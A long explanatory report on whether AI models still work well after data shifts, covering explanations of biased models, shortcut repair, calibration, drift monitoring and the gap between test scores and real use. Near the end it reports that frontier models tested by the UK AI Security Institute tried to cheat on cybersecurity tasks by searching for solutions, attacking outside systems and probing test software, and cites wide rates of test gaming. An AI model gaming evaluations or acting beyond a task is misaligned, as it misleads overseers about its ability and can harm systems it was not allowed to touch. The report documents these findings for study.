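*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

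On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points, or 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with explanations. Explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval includes both no recovery and recovery of more than half the loss, but not full recovery.

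According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so the clinicians had the information they needed to reject the model's advice. To do so, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area has nothing to do with the lungs and conclude that the model is wrong. These were written cases in a survey, and clinicians treating real patients might take more care or have less time.

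Trials with accurate models don't show whether explanations reveal or repair a model's problems. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, but the difference between the last two could be due to chance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but that study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that only persuaded people to agree with the AI would have made them more accurate in that study and less accurate with the biased model.

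Many studies measure trust or satisfaction instead of accuracy. In one that the reviewers rated highly, 118 people preferred counterfactual pictures to LIME and another kind of heat map for both trust and satisfaction. However, the participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust helps only if the model is reliable. The reviewers rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those they assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

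### Repairing a model after finding the shortcut

If a developer knows which part of the input is irrelevant, the gradient can become part of training. In 2017 Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez had people mark irrelevant regions and added a penalty to the usual loss. In simplified form, they minimised

ℓ(h(x), y) + λ · Σ Aᵢ · (∂ ln p / ∂xᵢ)²,

where Aᵢ is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the others, and p is the model's stated probability. Training then pushes the model's sensitivity to the marked pixels towards zero. Somebody has to mark the pixels, and a shortcut such as overall sharpness doesn't occupy any particular ones.

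Concept bottleneck models let people make corrections in words. They first score an image for concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then calculate the answer from those scores, usually with a simple weighted sum. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to mark the irrelevant concepts that two such models had learned. One task was to classify images of waterbirds and landbirds on mismatched backgrounds, from the set that Sagawa and colleagues had used to test group DRO.

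Deleting the marked concepts isn't enough, because the model may have learned little else. Ordinary retraining on the same data isn't enough either. After the users deleted concepts such as "beach", "sea" and "forest", one retrained model replaced them with "water" and "bamboo".

Enouen and Galhotra's own method, CBDebug, changes the training data. It pairs each picture's scores for the marked concepts with the picture's label, then makes a second dataset by shuffling the labels, which breaks any link between label and background. A classifier learns to tell the shuffled pairs from the real ones, and its probabilities set each picture's weight in training, as in the correction for covariate shift. In the cow photographs, cows on sand make up 2.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so they get a weight of 10, while cows on grass get about 0.5. CBDebug also blends images of the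 marked concepts into the more typical pictures.

The table gives accuracy in the worst group. MetaShift is another set of photographs with a known shortcut.

| Model and task | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
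| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved all four without lowering average accuracy. But the 51.9% is an average over sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Reweighting without the blended images did slightly better there, at 55.6%. When a language model instead of a person chose the concepts to delete, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

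Other experiments also suggest that retraining matters more than deletion. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that removing background concepts from one bird model without retraining it raised accuracy by 40 points on landbirds over water, but lowered it by 23 points on waterbirds over land and 53 points on waterbirds over water. Retraining with only bird concepts raised accuracy in the two worst groups by 10 and 6 points.

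Concepts can also guide the choice of training examples. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects a subset of the bird pictures that covers a wide range of concepts. In this subset, 18.8% of the pictures have the unusual background, compared with under 10% for rival methods. Some of the benefit comes from this better balance. Worst-group accuracy was 52.3% with a random subset and 63.7% with a subset that had the same balance but made no other use of concepts. The full method was more accurate than either.

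Methods that start from group labels repair the problem more fully. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) compares methods on the bird task. The best concept model reached 72.0% accuracy in the worst group, while group DRO reached 86.0% and another method based on groups reached 92.9%. So developers who already know the shortcut and can label the groups don't need explanations to repair the model. But marking a few dozen concepts is much less work than labelling every picture, and may be all that a hospital can manage.

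### Switching off internal features

Joseph and colleagues tried to repair CLIP without retraining it. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on pictures with the shortcut than on pictures without it, and set those features to zero. In the best layer for each task, this raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1% on the celebrity photographs and from 22.4% to 24.6% on the birds. When they accepted a loss of up to four points in the other groups, the figures rose to 86.7% and 36.6%, though the bird figure was still below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two kinds of bird.

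The method worked better against misleading words written on objects, the weakness that adversarial training of CLIP had failed to remove. Switching off 495 of the 49,152 features raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on one set of such pictures, from 63% to 67% on a second and from 54% to 79% on a third, while lowering accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. Another defence, which adds a learned prefix to the category names, did about as well, and combining the two raised accuracy on the third set to 88%. Writing may be easier to switch off than a background because CLIP represents it with a few distinct features, whereas land and water are harder to separate from the rest of the scene.

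Researchers had also hoped that classifiers built from a few nameable features would handle data shift better, because they would have fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on the internal activity of a language model, Gemma 2 9B. They compared a classifier trained on at most 128 sparse-autoencoder features with an ordinary logistic regression trained on the raw activity. In eight tasks they changed the test data, for example by translating it, and the classifier trained on raw activity usually did better.

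One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 in French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was clear but misleading, because the feature was a shortcut that the French phrase didn't activate at all.

Smith and colleagues got a similar result for harmful requests disguised with new tricks. A linear classifier on the model's raw activity detected these requests nearly perfectly. A classifier using about 20 of the autoencoder's features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority, although it still considers the autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained failures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) is less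 negative. In its tests of detecting whether a question can be answered, features transferred unevenly between datasets, but so did classifiers on the raw activity.

In vision, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, state that the features improve performance on shifted data. Their own figures are more mixed. They trained classifiers on ImageNet with and without the autoencoder and tested them on four shifted sets:

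| Network | Rebuilt ImageNet test | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0% → 75.5% | 62.2% → 63.4% | 58.2% → 61.8% | 75.2% → 66.3% |
| CLIP | 70.2% → 72.5% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 57.5% → 55.8% |
| ResNet | 68.6% → 66.4% | 28.8% → 25.4% | 5.0% → 2.6% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

Accuracy rose in five of the twelve comparisons and fell in seven. The average over the four sets fell slightly even for DINOv2 and CLIP. The autoencoders were trained on ImageNet's photographs, which may explain the large drop on artworks.

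Two papers trace the problem to how autoencoders learn. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that they learn to copy a network's activity on their own training data, which doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning on other data. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) suggests that the usual training encourages autoencoders to learn shortcuts. Features learned with its modified training method did as well as or better than those from the usual method on most of its tests, including one for removing shortcuts, so later autoencoders may transfer better than these did.

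### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions developers should stop explaining opaque models and build models that people can read directly. A simple explanation that agreed with the model in every case could replace the model, but one that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and nobody knows in advance which those are. Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. Her example was a set of three short rules, using only age, sex and number of earlier offences, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that some American courts use.

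Epic's first sepsis model partly supports her view. Anyone who could see its formula could also see which inputs reflected what doctors already suspected, but a readable formula is no safeguard if the model's owner keeps it secret.

Images are harder to make readable, because a pixel has no meaning of its own. Concept bottleneck models are meant to solve this, but Enouen and Galhotra started from the premise that they learn shortcuts too. In their view, some designs make the shortcuts explicit, so that people can find and remove them. Others have a problem called leakage, in which the score for one concept also carries information about something else. For example, a model might appear to use "hooked beak" when its score for that concept partly reflects the sea in the image.

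People can also miss mistakes made by a model they can read. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people predicted flat prices with the help of a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had more information to deal with. The same could happen with any detailed explanation of an opaque model.

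The evidence is strongest that explanations help people find shortcuts, provided that the shortcut is visible and someone confirms the suspicion by changing the input. There is partial evidence that explanations help repair a model, but most of the improvement comes from retraining on rebalanced data after a person has marked the problem. The evidence is weakest that explanations help users catch a model's errors. The one large trial that tested this with a biased model found no clear benefit.

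## Can a system or its operators notice that it has stopped working well?

Some safeguards, unlike explanations, are meant to flag problems without a person judging each case. A model can assign low confidence to an answer or give no answer, and its operators can test whether the incoming data have changed. These methods all compare new cases with old ones, usually before anyone knows the correct answers for the new ones.

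### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

A classifier usually gives a probability for every possible answer, and the highest of these is its confidence. If confidence fell whenever accuracy fell, users would know when to ignore the model. To check this, researchers sort predictions into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap:

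ECE = Σ (nₛ / n) · |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|,

where group s contains nₛ of the n predictions. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half of its predictions and right about 88% of them, and 60% confident in the other half and right about 50%. The gaps are 2 and 10 points, so the ECE is 6 points.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. As the distortions got stronger, accuracy fell and so did calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. The standard repair, temperature scaling, lowers a network's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose the constant that gives the best probabilities on held-out data. This worked well on ordinary test pictures, but calibration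 error rose sharply with stronger distortions because the constant stays the same when accuracy drops.

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. If one network gives a strange picture a 95% probability of being a cow and another gives it a 95% probability of being a camel, the average is about 50% for each. On strongly distorted pictures, ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error of the methods tested, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. The gain didn't come from size alone, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better than smaller ones.

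Developers can also recalibrate a model on deliberately damaged pictures. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) adds increasing amounts of one kind of damage to the calibration pictures, then uses unlabelled pictures from the new setting to choose the most suitable amount. This reduced calibration error under both natural and artificial shifts. The method presumably depends on the damage lowering accuracy about as much as the real shift does. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) still called for closer study of how such repairs behave under natural shifts.

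The pictures discussed so far all belong to one of the model's known classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them pictures from a completely different dataset. Most methods gave wrong answers with high confidence.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some developers add a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data, so that a person can deal with them. The simplest detectors flag any input on which the classifier's confidence is low. Others look at the classifier's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before the answer. If z is the list of features for a new input, μ_c their average for training class c, and Σ a matrix describing how they usually vary, the detector calculates

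d = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and flags the input if this distance to the nearest class is large.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach can be reliable. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns whatever separates cats from dogs. Its training doesn't require it to learn what separates both from aeroplanes, so an aeroplane may have the features it uses to recognise dogs. Its confidence measures how strongly it favours "dog" over "cat", not whether the picture shows either animal.

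In one test, researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the features it computed for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Confidence was also a poor way to detect unfamiliar pictures in larger models. The researchers tested 14 ImageNet classifiers, setting each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. They sometimes mistook familiar pictures for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs from the same source as the training data show several objects, so a classifier is unsure which label to give. The detectors separated these photographs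 from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

The test with text is less convincing. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the examples from a second collection of sentence pairs instead of flagging them. The second collection poses the same task with the same three answers, so the model may have judged many of the pairs correctly. Flagging those would have wasted someone's time.

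The obvious fixes have drawbacks. Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated pictures improved detection on most tests, but lowered its accuracy on shifted versions of familiar pictures by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the classifier later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

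Ensembles, the best method in Ovadia and colleagues' tests, don't solve the problem either. The networks in an ensemble disagree partly because their training data leave several rules possible. With more pictures of cats and dogs, the networks converge on one rule for telling them apart, so they may also agree more about an aeroplane, which is neither. Ensembles are therefore more useful for a blurry photograph of a dog, where "dog" is one of the options, than for an object whose correct label isn't among them.

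Detection improves with larger models, but slowly. To find the limit of what any detector based on features could do, the researchers trained a simple classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, though a real developer wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC on the hardest test was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best practical detector did worse. The researchers accept that training on many classes generally improves detection.

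An operator needs to know whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong, and the model's confidence is a sensible though unreliable guide to that. The operator may not need to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, which Li and colleagues consider the right question. Every X-ray in a new hospital comes from a different distribution, so a detector that flagged them all would be correct, but it would be useless if the model read them well.

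### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It needs calibration cases, which are labelled cases not used in training. For each one, the developer calculates a score, s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a high score means the model did badly.

Suppose nine calibration photographs of animals have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the highest of these, 0.80, so each set includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives a new photograph 70% for cow, 25% for horse and 5% for camel, the set contains cow and horse.

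The proof relies on the new photograph also having a score, though nobody knows it yet. If all ten photographs come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The new photograph's score therefore exceeds the other nine at most one time in ten, and the rest of the time its correct answer is in the set. With n calibration cases and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

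The argument fails if the new case comes from a different source, because its score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order. The classifier that recognised cows by the grass is an extreme example. On ordinary photographs its first answer is right 95% of the time, so with a 90% guarantee and plenty of calibration cases, every set contains just that answer. On the desert farm, only 10% of the sets would contain the right animal, but each would still contain one answer, so operators could not detect the failure by looking at the sets.

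The guarantee is also an average over all cases. A method that is right for 95% of common cases and 45% of cases in a group that makes up a tenth of the total still reaches 90% overall.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use the same idea to check summaries of medical records written by a language model. A second model gives each sentence of a summary a score for how well the record supports it, and the system flags sentences below a threshold for a clinician to review. The researchers wanted at most 15% of summaries to contain an unsupported sentence that the system hadn't flagged. If R is the share of n calibration documents in which this happens, they choose the threshold with the fewest flags for which

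n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.15.

With 350 calibration documents, that allows at most 51 such failures. On new documents from the same five collections, 5.7% to 12.8% of summaries had an unsupported sentence that the system did not flag, and it had to flag only 8% to 24% of sentences.

A second check looks for important facts that a summary leaves out. It also met its target, but the guarantee doesn't limit how much work this creates for the clinician. On the three collections with the longest documents, the check met its target by sending the clinician 62% to 72% of the original text.

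Bedi and colleagues also tested the thresholds under changed conditions. When two clinicians replaced the language model that had supplied the correct answers, the unchanged thresholds still caught 88% of the sentences that the clinicians considered unsupported. In notes of doctors' conversations, the check for missing facts failed to catch an average of 6.7% of them by one clinician's judgement and 21% by the other's, against a target of 15%, but this test used only 15 documents. The researchers report that thresholds are less reliable when moved to documents of a different kind or length, and they advise recalibrating in each new setting, which requires labelled documents. A hospital needs at least 19 of these to certify the check for missing facts with 95% confidence, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 5%.

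### What a guarantee costs after a shift

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a person. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, and coverage is the share of cases it answers. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much labelled data is needed to certify 90% precision.

If 95% of the model's answers are correct, 179 answered calibration cases give it an 80% chance of getting the certificate. Certifying fifty groups separately, such as fifty types of patient, takes 450 cases per group. If only 91% of the answers are correct, each group needs 13,407 cases, because it takes a lot of data to tell 91% from 90%. There may therefore be too little data to prove that a model just above the 90% limit is good enough.

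After certification, the researchers changed the data, which consisted of requests to a virtual assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning that the assistant has no category for them, so any answer is wrong. The share of out-of-scope requests often changes. It is 18% in the dataset's official test set, compared with 6% in the data the researchers used for calibration.

Raising it to 30% created a label shift, and the old threshold's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old cases using the exact new shares raised precision to 93.5%, but the assistant answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, it answered 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

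Priye and colleagues also simulated a pure concept shift by turning some of the model's confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Reweighting can't correct this kind of shift. With 5% of these answers changed, recalibrating on newly labelled cases brought precision back to 91.3% but roughly halved coverage. With 10% changed, no threshold passed and the assistant answered nothing, probably because no confidence threshold can guarantee 90% precision when a tenth of even the most confident answers are wrong.

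A monitor that obtained the correct answers for 5% of requests was also slow to detect changes. After 2,000 checks, it had detected a 2.5% concept shift only 11.3% of the time. Small changes are hard to detect because a test needs many labelled cases. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, a single statistical test needs roughly 540 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If staff label 5% of cases, the system will have handled about 11,000 cases by then.

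### Drift tests and late answers

Most operators can't promptly label even 5% of cases, because the correct answer doesn't exist yet. A bank learns months later whether a borrower has defaulted. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music streaming service whose model predicts, a week before a subscription expires, whether the customer will fail to renew within 30 days of expiry. The company has to wait 37 days to score each prediction.

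Operators therefore often monitor the inputs instead. In medicine, Rotalinti (2026) notes, these may change because new equipment measures more accurately or because patients differ in age or diet. A common check is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For one feature, such as heart rate, let F(v) be the share of cases with a value of v or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

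D = max over v of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|.

If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the operator records drift.

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AEGIS* on real data from two hospitals. They ran the test on 34 features of intensive care patients, with a stricter limit to allow for the number of tests. They then combined the results into a drift score from 0 to 1 and flagged scores above 0.3. They compared batches of patients from both hospitals with a reference group from Hospital A, using 100 batches of each size per hospital.

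| Patients per batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Average drift score, Hospital B | Hospital B batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

No batch from Hospital A caused a false alarm. But a small hospital might take months to see 500 suitable patients, and the alarm would come only after the model had handled them all.

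The two hospitals differ by the same amount in every row, yet the average score rises more than tenfold because larger batches make the same difference easier to detect. The score therefore measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. With 100,000 cases on each side, the test at the usual 5% significance level flags a gap of about 0.6 percentage points in a single feature. A change that small may well have no effect on the model's accuracy.

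A large change in the inputs can be harmless if the model barely uses the changed feature or if the new cases are easier. Tests that check only the inputs can't detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct answers change for the same inputs. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but the model may have stopped working well even if no alarm goes off.

### From an alarm to an estimate of accuracy

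The same drift can also have different causes that call for different responses. In the streaming example, recorded listening time might fall because customers really listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It might also fall because the company's software fails to match some customers with their listening records and enters zero instead. Those customers are no more likely to leave than before, but the model now scores them as if they were.

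Leest and colleagues simulated both problems and tried to estimate the model's F1 score without new labels. One existing method reweights old customers to match the new inputs, which is right if the customers have changed. Another pairs each new record with a similar old one and reuses the old record's answer, which is right if only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate of the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

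| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Pairing with old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records go missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the problem it assumes but badly for the other. When both problems occurred together, an operator would have done better to assume that nothing had changed than to use these methods.

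The researchers' own method recreates the new conditions in old data for which the correct answers are known. Companies can often see from their software's logs that, say, half of the listening records failed to load. The method deletes the same share of records from the old data and fills the gaps the same way the live system does. It then reweights the old customers to match the new ones, using only features the fault hasn't affected, runs the model on the altered data, and compares its predictions with the known answers. The method repeats the test without that fault to estimate how much a repair would help.

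In the streaming example with missing data, the combined method's estimate of the model's accuracy was off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. It usually gave the smallest error across the datasets and types of fault.

In a simulation of twelve weeks with five faults, the size of an alarm could be a poor guide to how much a repair would help. In week 6, a large share of customer profiles failed to load, but repairing this would have gained less than repairing a changed code for payment methods. In week 12, repairing out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score slightly. The method also missed a sharp fall in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The researchers don't know the cause, but the fall also occurred without their simulated faults, so the method had no log entry to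 copy. In most tests, they also gave the method a list of the faults present, which a real company would have to find first.

### Legal duties and AEGIS

The law increasingly requires AI systems to be monitored after release. The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a diagnostic image classifier, which is high-risk because medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime, and lists adversarial examples and poisoned training data among the threats. Under Article 72, as *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) explains, providers must monitor their systems after release, collect data on their performance and keep the technical documentation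 up to date. Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. The EU's existing Medical Devices Regulation, which already requires surveillance after release, continues to apply alongside the Act.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning by June 2026. Its non-binding guidance of August 2025 lets a manufacturer submit a plan listing future changes to a model and the tests each must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency also collects reports of harmful events, but a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as one. Boris Babic and colleagues reviewed 943 such reports on 823 devices from 2010 to 2023 and judged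 the reporting system insufficient for assessing whether these devices are safe and effective.

Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither the American nor the European rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. AEGIS, the framework they tested on the two hospitals, sets a fixed procedure for these decisions. In each round, it tests the model in use on a new batch of patients. It also trains a candidate replacement on all the data collected so far and tests it on a fixed, reserved set of patients. It then approves the candidate, approves it with extra monitoring, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. A separate alarm applies only to the model in use.

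It is useful to decide separately whether to accept a replacement model and whether to raise an alarm about the old one, because a replacement can be ready while the old model is failing, or both can be unsafe. In the last round of the sepsis experiment, the researchers deliberately corrupted the data. The replacement caught only 42.8% of sepsis cases, so AEGIS rejected it and also raised an alarm about the old model. The researchers designed most of the later rounds to produce particular decisions, so these rounds show that the rules run as written but don't show that they would catch an unplanned failure.

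The thresholds are only illustrations, and some look too tight. A fall of more than 1.5 points in sensitivity sends a candidate to review, but sensitivity varied by 3 points over the first six rounds, when all the data came from one hospital and nothing was wrong. In a second experiment, on brain scans, the alarm went off when the average overlap between the model's outline of the tumour and an expert's fell from 0.748 to 0.745. With about 200 patients in a batch and a standard deviation above 0.3, chance alone would often cause a difference several times as large.

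AEGIS's drift score measures only changes in the inputs. The framework relies on its performance checks to detect when the same symptoms have come to indicate something different, and these checks need confirmed diagnoses for the new patients.

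## Do today's general-purpose language models still show the gap?

A general-purpose language model such as Claude or GPT can answer questions, write software and interpret pictures with a single network. The best ones are extremely capable. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's cybersecurity skill as "Critical", the company's top level.

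When a machine can check each answer, users hardly need a test score. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty proof however unusual the problem is, so a model that does worse than expected wastes time but doesn't mislead anyone. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. But no program can check whether a headache is dangerous, and for most advice people have to rely on how well the model usually does. Test scores are the usual evidence for that.

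A model may do worse in use than in a test for four reasons. Real cases may be unlike its training data, or the test questions may have leaked into that data. People may leave out important facts or ignore a good answer from the model. The product people use may also differ from the version that researchers tested.

### What is new to a model trained on the internet?

Researchers can list the hospitals that supplied a pneumonia model's training X-rays, so they know that any other hospital is new to the model. Developers train a language model on text from much of the internet, then on people's ratings of its answers and on practice tasks. They seldom publish all this data, so outsiders usually can't check whether it included a particular question.

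Even with all the training data, someone would have to decide what counts as new. A test might ask how long a train journey takes if it starts at 9:40 and ends at 11:15. That exact sentence may not be in the training data, but thousands of similar problems with other times will be, so the question would be new only in its wording. Researchers had the same difficulty deciding which drawings were new to CLIP.

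Some questions are certainly new to a model because the correct answer changed after training ended. "When is the deadline to register to vote?" has a different answer at each election, although the words stay the same. This is a concept shift, and a model can only get the answer right from old data by luck. In AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024), an Anthropic manager said one reason for wrong answers was that the company didn't train its model often enough to keep up with specific elections. A product can look up the current deadline instead, but then its accuracy also depends on the search and the websites.

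### Leaked questions and answers

Public tests end up on the internet, and so in training data. Suppose a share c of the test questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, while its accuracy on the others is a. Its score is then

c + (1 − c) · a.

If a model answers 70% of new questions correctly and has memorized the answers to the fifth of a test's questions that leaked into its training data, it scores 76% on that test. The extra six points come from memory and disappear when it faces new questions.

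Researchers can measure this by writing new questions that match the old ones, as Recht and colleagues did with photographs for ImageNet. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a public collection of school problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests they had partly memorised them. But many of the leading models lost very little, so leaked questions explained only a small part of their high scores.

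Newer models can also find the answers during the test, because many are agents that can run programs and browse the web. Rewriting the questions doesn't prevent this. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five tried to break the rules, at rates ranging from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the test software for answers. These figures measure attempts, so they don't show how much any score rose. The institute treats them as lower limits because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

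Models differ greatly in how often they game a test. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gaming at such different rates could change how models rank on a leaderboard as well as their scores.

### People asking chatbots about symptoms

A model can be able to produce the right answer and still not help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

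Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. The control group mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

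The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best course of action, tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users named one in a third of cases, the control group did so in about 47%. Chatbot users chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

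Much of the loss in the table occurred because the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation. They did so in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important facts. The user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The 95% is therefore partly the result of an easy test, because doctors had already chosen which facts to include.

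Users then lost about half of the remaining accuracy, because they often left the model's correct suggestion out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

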